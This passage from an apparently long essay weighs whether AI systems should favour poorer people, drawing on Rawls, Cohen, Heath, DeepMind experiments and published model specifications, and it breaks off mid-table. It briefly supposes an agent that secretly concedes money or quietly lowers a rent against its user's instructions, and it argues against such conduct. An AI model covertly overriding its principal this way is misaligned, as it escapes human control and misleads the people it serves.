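Cohen's argument may apply to fewer cases because of AI. No one has to offer a language model a higher salary to get more work from it. If AI takes over skilled work, the people who can demand more money will mostly be investors, and Cohen explicitly set aside the incentive argument for returns on capital.

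### Murphy and unjust institutions

In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), Liam Murphy rejects the idea that different basic principles apply to institutions and people. On his view, called monism, the reasons for a fair tax system are also reasons for individuals to act. Institutions are useful because they reduce what each person has to do, but justice isn't only about institutions.

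The disagreement matters most when institutions are unjust. Suppose Ana lives in a country with almost no benefits and has $1,000 to spare. She could give it to Ben or to a campaign for a law that would pay $2,000 to each of 100,000 poor people. If her money raises the campaign's chance of success by one in a million, donating to the campaign is worth $200 to the poor on average, so she should give the money to Ben. If it raises the chance by one in 100,000, the donation is worth $2,000, so the campaign is better. A monist can make this comparison directly, while a strict defender of Rawls's division would call the gift to Ben charity.

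Rawls held that individuals have a duty to support just institutions where they exist and to help create them where they don't, at least if the burden is modest. Valentini (2021) writes in *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances* that many philosophers use this duty to connect what justice requires of states with what it requires of people when states fail.

An AI system could easily follow much of this duty. It could refuse to help Ana hide income from the tax office, and it could tell Ben about a benefit he hasn't claimed. Neither requires it to favour poorer people in its own decisions.

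Legal tax avoidance is a harder case. An accountant who finds Ana a loophole worth $2,000 barely affects the budget, but an AI assistant that finds it for a million people like her costs the treasury $2 billion, enough to pay $2,000 to a million people like Ben. Refusing to mention the loophole would be disloyal to Ana, who could get the same advice from an accountant. The AI's developer could instead report the loophole to the tax authority, so that the legislature can decide whether to close it.

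Acting on the duty to create just institutions is riskier for an AI than for a person. Ana can campaign for higher taxes because she is one citizen among millions. A model that steered a billion users towards the same tax policy would interfere with a decision that belongs to voters.

### The defences of Rawls, applied to AI

Andrew Williams defended Rawls in 1998 by arguing that rules of justice should be public, so that people can tell whether others are following them. Anyone can look up a tax rate, but it is hard to tell whether a worker turned down extra shifts because she was exhausted or because she wanted to push up her pay. One reply is that people often can't tell whether an employer is prejudiced either, and prejudice is still unjust.

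The publicity defence is much weaker for AI. A developer can publish a fairness rule, and an auditor can test the system on 10,000 applications that differ only in the applicant's income. The system may not follow its rule, just as GPT-4o usually failed to minimise inequality when prompted to. But researchers could measure that failure, whereas Ben cannot measure Ana's motives. A secret fairness rule would still fail the publicity requirement.

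Another defence is that Cohen and Murphy demand too much of people. If Ana had to test every decision by its effect on the worst off, she would have little room for a life of her own. Cohen partly answers this objection by allowing for reasonable self-interest, and he later extended that allowance to the priority people give to others they care about. Cheng thinks Rawls has a better answer in his account of freedom, on which people within just institutions don't have to justify to everyone else the value they place on their own aims.

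An AI system has no career or family for a fairness rule to disrupt, so unless it has interests of its own, it can't claim an exemption from the rule for itself. But the rule can still burden the person it acts for. If Ana's bargaining agent concedes an extra $500 to Ben, Ana pays it. Her freedom to favor her own interests can therefore extend to the agent, which wouldn't have that freedom on its own account. A public housing office's ranking system inherits no such freedom, because the office has no private life to protect.

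Cohen would say that Ana's freedom has limits and that she shouldn't use every advantage she has over someone poorer. But he wanted people to hold back because they cared about equality. If an agent secretly concedes $500, Ana is poorer but no more just. His argument supports offering her a setting that splits the gains evenly with poorer people more than it supports building in a rule she can't switch off.

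In *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, Samuel Scheffler (2006) defends Rawls on different grounds. He denies that Rawls's focus on institutions excuses unlimited selfishness or leads to only meagre redistribution. According to Cheng, Scheffler holds that the values of personal life, such as loyalty to friends, are as fundamental as political values such as equality, and that a society can respect both by giving institutions the main responsibility for equality.

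Cheng objects that this doesn't explain why personal conduct should be irrelevant to whether a society is just. If most people in a country voluntarily gave part of their after-tax income to the poor, the country would seem more just, even though its institutions hadn't changed.

This objection is serious, but Scheffler's pluralism still explains why an AI adviser or bargaining agent should be loyal to Ana, much as a lawyer should, even if equality matters too. But it gives a housing office no reason to avoid a fairness rule, since the office owes loyalty to no particular applicant.

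Lloyd, in *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, argues that Cohen misunderstands both the purpose of the difference principle and how liberal Rawls's ideal society is. A single person's choices about work hardly affect the basic structure, which partly supports Rawls's view. But when a company whose model has a billion users changes how the model bargains or ranks applicants, it changes an enormous number of transactions at once, so its decision is more like passing a law than choosing a job.

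### Whether AI belongs to the basic structure

Gabriel argues that some AI systems have become part of the basic structure. They help determine who gets welfare, credit, insurance and housing, so they profoundly affect people's lives. They also affect background justice, because they make people's future opportunities depend on their past choices, as when a missed payment lowers a credit score and makes the next loan more expensive.

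If Gabriel is right, such a system should do as much for the worst off as any alternative design could, not just leave them better off than they are now. An organisation's private goals also can't justify the system by themselves, and the system's developers should test it and explain in ordinary language how well it works.

Someone might reply that people must obey the law but don't have to use a chatbot. Cohen anticipated this kind of reply in 1997. He argued that if the basic structure includes only coercive institutions, it leaves out much of family life, which shapes people's prospects as deeply as many laws do. Including everything with profound effects would bring in ordinary habits and choices, and Rawls could then no longer separate institutions from conduct. Even which laws belong to the basic structure is disputed. *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* describes a conventional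 view that limits it roughly to constitutional liberties, taxes and transfers, which excludes contract law.

Even if AI belongs to the basic structure, it doesn't follow that each system should favour the worse off in each decision. Courts are surely part of that structure, and a fairer court system would give a poorer litigant a good lawyer rather than expect the richer litigant's lawyer to argue less well.

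The difference principle judges the whole structure by how well the worst off do under it. Murphy (2012) reads Rawls as including property and contract law in the same structure as taxes and transfers. Like maximin, the principle therefore favours giving Ana the apartment only if the $2,000 reaches Ben. So putting AI in the basic structure means judging it by how the worst off do, but the choice of design still depends on whether institutions make the transfers.

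The answer also varies with what the system does.

| Role | Case for including it in the basic structure | What justice would then require |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Mixed: huge reach, but most answers matter little | Good advice for people who can't pay much |
| Bargaining agent | Weak for one deal, stronger if rich people always have better agents | Wider access to good agents |
| Price-setter | Strong for rent, credit and insurance, weak for most other goods | Market rules and transfers that together help the worst off |
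| Public allocator | Strong | Public criteria that give weight to the worst off |

Gabriel thinks search engines and recommendation systems probably have profound effects, but he finds it less clear that they are needed for background justice. For systems outside the basic structure, he suggests "duties of deployment", which require developers to support just institutions and not undermine them. This applies Rawls's duty to the companies that build AI.

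If an AI adviser is part of society's basic structure, that might justify concern about a company that reserves its best model for people who can pay $200 a month. If Ana can pay and Ben can't, and only Ana's application improves, the company has widened a gap in opportunity even though it treated each customer honestly. The adviser's place in the basic structure would not justify giving Ana worse help, and a cheaper version for Ben would narrow the gap without doing so.

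### What firms owe

The philosopher Joseph Heath offers an ethics for companies that fits the institutional design well. Society lets firms compete for profit because competition usually makes markets efficient. According to a review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Heath concludes that firms should not profit from market failures but have no general duty to promote social justice. Polluting a river or exploiting customers' ignorance is therefore wrong even where the law allows it. Heath also lists duties to treat prices as given and not to oppose regulation that corrects market failures.

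This view would restrict AI pricing more than it might seem. The landlord who must charge everyone the same rent has a pricing system that sets it at $3,000, which leaves the second apartment empty. If competition would bring the rent down to $1,000, a system that acted as though it faced competition would charge $1,000 and fill both apartments.

| Rent | Landlord's gain | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Surplus |
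|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $0 | $3,000 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 | $4,200 |

Ben gets a home even though no rule favours low earners. But Ana gains ten times as much, so market-preserving conduct does not replace redistribution. The landlord also gives up $1,000, which many firms would do only if the law required it.

Customers' agents need the same restraint. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* argues that Heath's approach must apply to everyone in a market, because managers can't keep it efficient if everyone else exploits its failures. Ana's agent could bargain hard over the rent but shouldn't send the landlord a hundred fake applications to make other applicants give up.

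In *Justice Failure*, Abraham Singer (2018) challenges Heath's reliance on the welfare state to take care of equality. He argues that managers have further responsibilities because real welfare states fall short, just as real markets do. In *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*, Blunden (2021) describes these as duties to alleviate injustice, including distributive injustice, and examines how they trade off against efficiency.

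It matters whether such a duty means refusing to profit from injustice or trying to repair it. Suppose a lender's AI system could charge $400 for a loan that costs $150 to provide, because the borrower's neighbourhood has no other lender. Charging $160 would help the borrower without raising anyone else's price, so no customer would have a reason to leave. Heath and Singer could agree on $160, since competition would also have lowered the price. A duty to repair injustice might require a price of $100, and the lender would then need another $50 from its owners or other customers, which is much closer to the built-in design and all its problems.

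Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, doubts that Heath's approach works in real markets at all. Lipsey and Lancaster's result partly supports this doubt, because meeting one condition for efficiency may not help when others are unmet. Still, a developer doesn't need a perfect market to see that lying to customers or helping landlords fix rents is harmful. Heath's approach gives clearer guidance on what an AI system should avoid than on what prices it should set.

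### Designing AI and institutions together

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel, argue that developers and governments should align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, rather than fix one and leave the other alone. Like Korinek and Balwit, they start from the fact that a system can serve its operator perfectly and still harm other people.

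Recommendation systems show how what a person wants can get lost between the user and the investors. A person wants meaningful contact with friends, but the system measures that as engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue, which reflects little of what the person wanted. Retraining the system may not help for long if the company still has to satisfy the same investors.

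Willingness to pay can lose information in a similar way. Suppose Ben bids $1,200 for an apartment because it is near his dialysis clinic, and someone else bids $1,200 for the view. A housing office might want to treat these identical bids differently. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why people want things and which shared norms apply, instead of only ranking their preferences. They don't rank fairness against efficiency, and they acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical. A housing office would also have to check Ben's reason, since other applicants could invent one.

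Joint design can be useful without a new theory of value. The apartment system's options are bad because it can assign a home but can't send money. A city could let it charge Ana $2,000 and give that money to Ben. Perhaps only people already on the waiting list could receive such payments, so that others don't apply just to collect one. The system could then give Ben the apartment unless he will receive more than $1,200 instead.

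This rule uses the efficient allocation when compensation is available and protects Ben when it isn't. If the city later cut the payment to $800, the system would go back that same day to giving him the apartment. Edelman and colleagues also point out that regulation often takes years to catch up with technology, and this quick response would help with that. But the developer couldn't create the arrangement alone, because only the city can authorise the payments.

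## Who has the authority to set a distributive rule

Even if a developer found a fairness rule that did a lot of good with few drawbacks, building it into its systems would mean deciding for everyone how much people like Ana should give up for people like Ben. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats this as a problem of legitimacy, separate from alignment. Legitimacy is about who has the right to choose a system's objectives, and whether the people living under those objectives accept that authority.

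### The authority objection

The objection to a developer setting such a rule has four premises:

1. People reasonably disagree about what distributive justice requires.
2. When they disagree but need one rule that binds them all, they should choose it by a procedure that treats them as equals.
3. An AI company is not such a procedure.
4. A fairness rule inside the company's systems binds people and makes some of them pay.

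If all four are true, the rule is a levy without representation.

The disagreement is hard to avoid by appealing to shared values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the more people a system has to satisfy, the fewer preferences they share. The preferences that remain are too abstract to guide the system. Almost everyone favours fairness, but that doesn't settle whether Ana or Ben gets the apartment. Proof that one answer was correct would justify the rule. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that without such proof there is a gap in the justification, which supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill with a fair procedure.

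In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) explains why the procedure matters by imagining a citizen who loses a political argument and still thinks the law is wrong. She can ask why a few hundred legislators should decide for her, and why they didn't give more weight to views like hers. The legislators can reasonably answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them, and that majority voting gives each view as much weight as is compatible with weighing all views equally. Nine Supreme Court judges have a weaker answer, although elected politicians appointed them. A developer's staff have an even weaker one, since neither voters nor elected politicians chose them.

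In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that a company executive who spends other people's money on social goals is "in effect imposing taxes" and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Suppose a developer's pricing software sets the rent for a million tenants. If it raises the monthly rent by $50 for half of them and lowers it by $50 for the rest, it moves $300 million a year from one group to the other. A city would need a council vote to do the same.

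The premise that the rule binds people is the weakest of the four. Steingrüber and Baum think critics of expert-chosen rules should focus on coercion, but those critics would then have to show that an AI system's rules can coerce people. Ana can drop a bargaining agent that concedes $500 to Ben, so if she knows about the rule and keeps the agent, it is hard to call the $500 a levy. She has no such choice if every landlord in town uses the same pricing software. A fairness rule therefore needs authority most where people can't avoid it, which is also where it can redistribute most.

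### Efficiency is also a choice

The main reply to the objection is that leaving out a fairness rule doesn't make a system neutral. In *Is Efficiency Biased?*, Liscow imagines a city that can build parks for $1 million each. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for a park and residents of a poor neighbourhood only $500,000, though a park would add equally to well-being in both. The efficient policy is to build only in the rich neighbourhood. A developer who trains the city's planning system to maximise willingness to pay is therefore choosing who gets parks, just as a developer who adds a fairness rule would be.

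The reply applies more to some things an AI system does than to others. Liscow calls a policy "rich-biased" if efficiency requires giving richer people more of a good, such as parks or clean air. But everyone would pay exactly $1 for $1, so efficiency is neutral when only money is at stake. If a factory's smoke costs a laundromat $100 in profit, the owner would pay $100 to stop it, whether she is rich or poor. Efficiency also doesn't determine how Ana and Ben should split the gains from a deal. So the charge of bias is strong against a system that allocates apartments by willingness to pay but weak against one that settles commercial disputes over money.

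It also matters who pays. If the rich neighbourhood funds its own park, poor residents lose nothing. If residents of the poor neighbourhood would pay only $500,000 for a park, giving them $600,000 in cash instead would leave them better off and save the city $400,000. Liscow objects to rich people getting more without paying for it, and he assumes that the effects "stick" because no later transfer makes up for them. He thinks legislatures can correct such effects more easily than courts or agencies.

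The reply shows that a developer must justify whichever rule it chooses, but not that it has the authority to choose. Waldron notes that legitimacy is partly comparative. If no legislature has said how a pricing system should treat poor customers, removing the developer's fairness rule still leaves the decision to a company rather than to voters.

Still, ordinary market pricing has some democratic backing that a fairness rule may lack. Legislators have always known that shops sell to whoever will pay, and they could set taxes with that in mind, but they may not know that a fairness rule exists. This backing is much weaker than a vote would provide. It also doesn't extend to a housing office's system that starts ranking applicants by willingness to pay, since the public never agreed to distribute public housing that way.

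### Whether following the user avoids the choice

A developer could try to avoid imposing either a fairness rule or a rule of willingness to pay by having its systems do what their users ask. Friedman's complaint doesn't apply to an agent who spends a principal's money as the principal wants. When a housing office tells its system to rank applicants by need, officials, rather than the developer, have made the distributive choice, and voters can hold them or their superiors responsible. A system that serves its users is therefore easier to defend on grounds of authority than one that maximises surplus.

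But if the office asks only for a "fair" allocation, the model has to decide what "fair" means. Hosseini and Khanna found in tests that the wording of a task can change who gets what. A developer can reduce this problem by having the model ask which criterion the office wants, or show how the list would change under each criterion.

The developer also decides whose instructions count. A landlord's pricing system affects Ben, but he isn't its user. If landlords and high earners can afford better systems, a policy of serving users will help them most. But the law already lets people hire lawyers and estate agents to act for them, and a legislature can regulate AI agents as it regulates those professions. A developer that chooses to serve users is relying on that legal arrangement rather than on its own view of how much Ana owes Ben.

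### A redistribution scheme trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a way to choose a distributive rule without relying on their own values. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they trained an AI system to design a redistribution scheme that people would vote for.

Four people played an investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller number, or 10 in the equal version. Players could keep their coins or put them in a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a "referee" shared it out. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the three poor players each put in their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how three standard schemes would divide it.

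| Scheme | What a player's payout depends on | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, since all shares are equal | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each scheme has a weakness. Equal shares let people take from the fund without contributing, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian scheme encourages investment but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian scheme leaves the rich player in this example with 7.5 coins, when she could have kept 10. In the experiments, poor players quickly learned to contribute more under that scheme, but rich players didn't.

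Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained the AI referee to win the imitators' votes. The resulting scheme was broadly liberal egalitarian but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. New groups of people played ten rounds under this scheme and ten under a rival scheme, then voted on which to use again. The AI's scheme won 66.2 percent of votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8 percent against the libertarian scheme and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, where each poor player had 2 or 4 coins, it won 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian scheme, too close to show which one players preferred.

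A majority of voters (63.3 percent) also preferred the AI's scheme to those of human referees, even though the researchers had trained the referees, 61 former players, for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. A version of the AI trained on simulated players who cared only about their own returns did worse. It gave most of the fund to the poor majority, the rich player stopped contributing, and the poor players lost out too.

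The votes gave some authority to the scheme used in the last four rounds. Each scheme's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so a 3–1 vote gave the less popular scheme a 25 percent chance. The players had good reason to accept the outcome, because all four had tried both schemes, had an equal say, and would live with the result.

The players' choice covers four people for four rounds and doesn't give the winning scheme authority over a fifth person, let alone a country. The players received their coins at random, whereas many voters think Ana deserves her salary. They also chose between two schemes that someone else had picked. The result is good evidence that a scheme might be popular, which a legislature could take into account. Koster and colleagues likewise reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt any policy designed this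 way.

Even a real election gives the majority only limited authority. Three poor players, for example, could outvote one rich player and take everything that player has. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that democratic decisions have authority because they publicly treat people as equals, and lose it when they clearly violate basic democratic or liberal rights. He also argues that a society must provide an economic minimum if everyone is to see that it treats them as equals. The case for a guaranteed minimum is therefore less disputed than the case for maximin, though people will still disagree about how high the minimum should be and who should pay for it.

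Waldron adds a limit on what people should vote on. If someone has to leave an overcrowded lifeboat, the passengers shouldn't vote on who it will be, but they may vote on whether to draw straws. Similarly, a town can vote to give priority to people at risk of homelessness, but it shouldn't vote on whether Ben gets an apartment.

### Choosing without knowing your position

Another approach is to make the choice impartial. Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), also at DeepMind, tested this idea in five studies.

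Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from four fields, some with many more trees than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help the players with the sparsest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the most. Some knew which field was theirs when they chose, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their field. The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst off.

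| Study | People recruited | What was distinctive | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels said only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 would mean, for example, that if 50 percent chose to help the worst off when they knew their field, 72 percent did so behind the veil. The estimate of 9.3 is very imprecise, and the larger studies are a better guide. The fifth study suggests that the effect depends partly on how researchers describe the principles.

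People who chose behind the veil were also more likely to keep choosing to help the worst off. In the second study, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Among those who had chosen to help the worst off but would now lose by it, 66 percent of the veil group stuck with their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had chosen without the veil. The veil didn't have this effect on people who had chosen the largest harvest. Participants' explanations suggested that fairness influenced their choices much more than fear of risk did.

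However, the experiment didn't offer participants the institutional design. Suppose the assistant can add 4 trees to the sparsest field or 10 to the densest. If the group could collect the 10 and share them equally between those two players, each would get 5, and both would do better than if the assistant helped only the sparsest field. Because participants couldn't choose this, their preference for helping the worst off is evidence about what people want when no transfer will follow. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing more principles, including one that guarantees a minimum and then maximises the harvest. The first three studies also recruited only people living in the UK.

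Choosing a rule impartially also doesn't give the chooser authority to impose it. The researchers told participants that each would be the only one choosing for their group, and that nobody would find out who had chosen. The other players were bots, but if they had been people, they would have had no say. Ronald Dworkin raised a related objection to Rawls in the 1970s, arguing that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind people as a real one does. The veil is a good way to find a rule worth proposing to voters, but it doesn't justify adopting that rule without asking them.

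### Asking the public about chatbots

Companies have since asked people directly about the rules for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. OpenAI ran pilot studies with a similar number of people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

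OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to turn public opinion into changes to the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Researchers and AI models turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

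This gave OpenAI useful information, but the company still chose the prompts and made the final decision. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also said that changes were less likely at higher levels of its hierarchy of instructions. The company acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

The exercise was also poorly suited to distributive questions. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience. Participants ranked whole responses and didn't have to weigh one principle against another, but a distributive rule is almost entirely about such trade-offs. Someone who likes cheaper rent for Ben may change their mind on learning that Ana's rent will rise by $50.

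The size of a citizens' panel matters less than who makes the final decision. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 ordinary members when it considered abortion law in 2016 and 2017, but its recommendations went to parliament, and voters then decided in a referendum. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public should help write the principles for AI systems instead of leaving companies to draft them alone.

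A poll might instead help to find the right rule. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently has a 55 percent chance of picking the better of two rules, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 84 percent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 almost always. If each has a 45 percent chance, the majority is more likely to be wrong as the group grows. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters influence one another and that the theorem could also support relying on a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which people dispute. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input, and adding safeguards against any one company monopolising AI.

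Worldwide polls also give an equal say to people with unequal stakes. Christiano thinks an equal say is most clearly just when people have roughly equal stakes in a decision. Tenants in a town have far more at stake in its housing system than chatbot users in another country do, but a global survey would give most of the votes to people with much less at stake.

### What would weaken the objection

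A developer should at least disclose any fairness rule its system applies. If a pricing system adds $50 to Ana's rent to fund a discount for Ben, both the landlord and Ana should be able to find out. OpenAI describes its published Model Spec as a reference point that people can use to criticise its approach, and a published fairness rule would serve the same purpose. Disclosure lets Ana complain, move or lobby her representatives, but if she has nowhere else to go, she still has to pay the levy.

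The developer could also leave the choice to whoever deploys the system. Friedman had no objection to a landlord spending her own money, as she does when she turns on a discount and pays for it from her profits. The argument weakens if she owns most of the apartments in town and raises other tenants' rents to cover the cost. A public housing office has a better claim to turn the rule on, because it answers to elected officials, but only if the law gives it that discretion.

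A legislative mandate answers the objection most fully. If a city council debates and passes a points system for housing, Ana can still think the rule is wrong, but she had an equal say in choosing the people who made it. The council can also change the rule when circumstances change, and a national legislature can adjust taxes to fit. This answer depends on elections and legislatures working reasonably well, as Waldron assumes. A mandate from an unelected government would give a developer legal protection but not the authority that comes from an equal say.

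Even a rule with a mandate needs an appeal process, because systems make mistakes about individuals. If the housing system records Ben's income as $52,000 instead of $25,000, he should be able to see the figure and have an official correct it. The official also needs the power to make exceptions. In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, including some whom a risk-scoring algorithm had singled out. Parents could appeal, but for years the courts read the law so strictly that a small error could cost a family its entire benefit. The government resigned over this in 2021.

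## What model specifications say and could say

When no law specifies how an AI system should treat poorer people, its developer's model specification is the main public document that could do so. OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution both cover honesty, harm and obedience at length, but neither sets a target for who should end up with what. Both are closer to leaving distributive fairness to institutions than to building it into the AI. They give less guidance on a problem created by leaving it to institutions, which is how a model should respond when someone wants its help to escape the taxes that pay for redistribution.

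### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", which has five levels of authority in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 revision with its predecessor and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
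| Root | The Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI | Root rules |
| Developer | A business that builds on the model | Root and system rules |
| User | The person using the product | Anything above |
| Guideline | The Model Spec's weakest defaults | Any instruction, or just the context |

The Spec also contains some defaults at the user level, such as objectivity, which people can switch off only by explicitly saying so.

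Suppose a landlord uses the model to set rents. The model should follow his instruction to charge as much as possible unless it conflicts with a higher rule, and root rules mostly prohibit actions such as breaking the law or contributing to a catastrophe. Ben is a tenant rather than a user, so he has no place in the ranking of whose instructions take priority.

OpenAI gives developers a lot of freedom partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will lose business. Competition may well protect the landlord from bad software, but it does much less for Ben, who didn't choose the software and may have few other places to live.

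OpenAI accepts that some people will dislike what its models do in particular cases, because it wants to avoid judging morality for everyone. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would violate the Model Spec if it insisted that the user first justify the business ethically. The model would presumably also help with a plan to raise rents, which is just as legal and usually less harmful.

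Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Uphold fairness" among the rules in the February 2025 version of the Spec. Under that rule, the model was supposed to treat people fairly by reasoning consistently about similar cases and avoiding stereotypes. This would protect Ben from getting worse advice because of his background, but it would not entitle him to an apartment that Ana would pay more for.

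The October 2026 revision organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of these could help someone in Ben's position. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A model that sets rents might therefore warn a landlord that an increase would probably leave a tenant homeless.

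It should then let the landlord decide. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". A model would be doing this if it gave Ben a discount because it predicted that voters would eventually want one.

The revision also weakened the guidance that comes closest to a duty of disclosure. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company told its models in September 2025 to minimise irreversible actions and disclose them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has now moved its guidance on side effects from the root level to the user level. So even if OpenAI extended this guidance to cover effects on who gets what, a landlord could tell the model to stop mentioning them.

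OpenAI left its red lines unchanged. One of them rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", which might cover a screening system designed to keep poor people out of a whole city's housing. It probably doesn't cover charging high rent.

### Claude's constitution and Microsoft's draft code

Askell and colleagues wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. The constitution explains the reasons for Claude's values and relies heavily on its judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules for action. The difference matters most in cases the documents don't address. OpenAI's ranking usually leaves these to the developer or user, while the constitution leaves more to Claude's judgement.

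Askell and colleagues list many values for Claude to weigh when a request could do harm, including equal and fair treatment, the protection of vulnerable groups, people's autonomy, the rule of law and the benefits of innovation. They don't assign weights to these values or set a distributive target.

Suppose a landlord asks Claude to identify the tenants with dementia because they won't notice a new fee. Protecting vulnerable people is a strong reason to refuse. If he instead asks for the market rent on an empty apartment, the same value gives Claude little reason to suggest a lower figure, even though some people can't afford the market rent.

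Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, to concentrate power illegitimately, and this covers economic power. Legitimacy depends largely on how people get power, whether courts and elections can still check it, and whether they act openly. A company that earned a trillion dollars by selling a better product could meet these criteria, so the rule doesn't limit inequality, but it helps protect the institutions that could. For example, Claude should refuse to help that company hide evidence from a regulator or blackmail legislators into dropping a tax.

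Small changes to the constitution could have large effects. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses it directly in training, both to create synthetic data and to rank responses. A vague sentence about favouring the poor could therefore influence cases its drafters never considered, such as how much effort Claude puts into a rich person's medical question.

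Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It would require Microsoft's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This ranking also fits with leaving distributive fairness to institutions, since a model that quietly lowered a rent against its user's instructions would be escaping human control. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

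### Five ways to draft a rule

Developers who want to say more about distribution have little guidance. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists on writing model specifications at all. The table lists five possible rules, from least to most built-in.

| Option | Possible wording |
|---|---|
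| Serve the principal | Pursue your principal's goals within the law. |
| Protect institutions | Also refuse to design artificial ways around taxes and benefit rules. |
| Disclose effects | When your work moves a lot of money between people, report who gains and who loses. |
| Weights on request | Give poorer people extra weight only if the organisation deploying you asks, and use the weights it sets. |
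| Default fairness | Where no public body has set a rule, favour the worse-off party up to a stated limit. |

Serving the principal is the simplest form of the institutional design, and default fairness is a form of the built-in design. OpenAI's Model Spec is closest to serving the principal, and it also allows weights on request from a developer or user. Claude's constitution is similar but does more to protect institutions, at least against fraud and seizures of power. A developer could combine institutional protection, disclosure and weights on request in one document.

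### The options applied to four cases

Suppose Ana now owns a profitable business and asks an AI model for an aggressive but legal tax plan. The model finds that she could save $20,000 a year by using a chain of shell companies to exploit a gap in the law.

Ben pays a landlord $1,200 a month. The city starts giving low earners $200 a month towards their rent, and the landlord asks his pricing system to set new rents. The system predicts that Ben and 39 neighbours who also get the benefit would pay $1,400 rather than move.

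A public housing office has ten apartments to fill and asks its AI system to choose the tenants.

Finally, an employer's AI agent negotiates salary with Ben's much weaker phone agent. The employer would pay up to $60,000, and Ben would accept anything above $45,000. Two equally good agents would settle at about $52,500, but the employer's agent can get Ben to accept $48,000.

| Option | Tax planning | Rent | Public housing | Pay |
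|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the principal | Designs the scheme | $1,400 | Follows the law and the office's criteria | $48,000 |
| Protect institutions | Declines the scheme but explains ordinary tax reliefs | $1,400, unless the rule also protects benefits | Same | $48,000, with no artificial scheme to avoid payroll tax |
| Disclose effects | Designs it and states the cost to the treasury | $1,400, with a report that the landlord captures the benefit | Shows who would gain under each criterion | $48,000, with a report comparing it with colleagues' pay |
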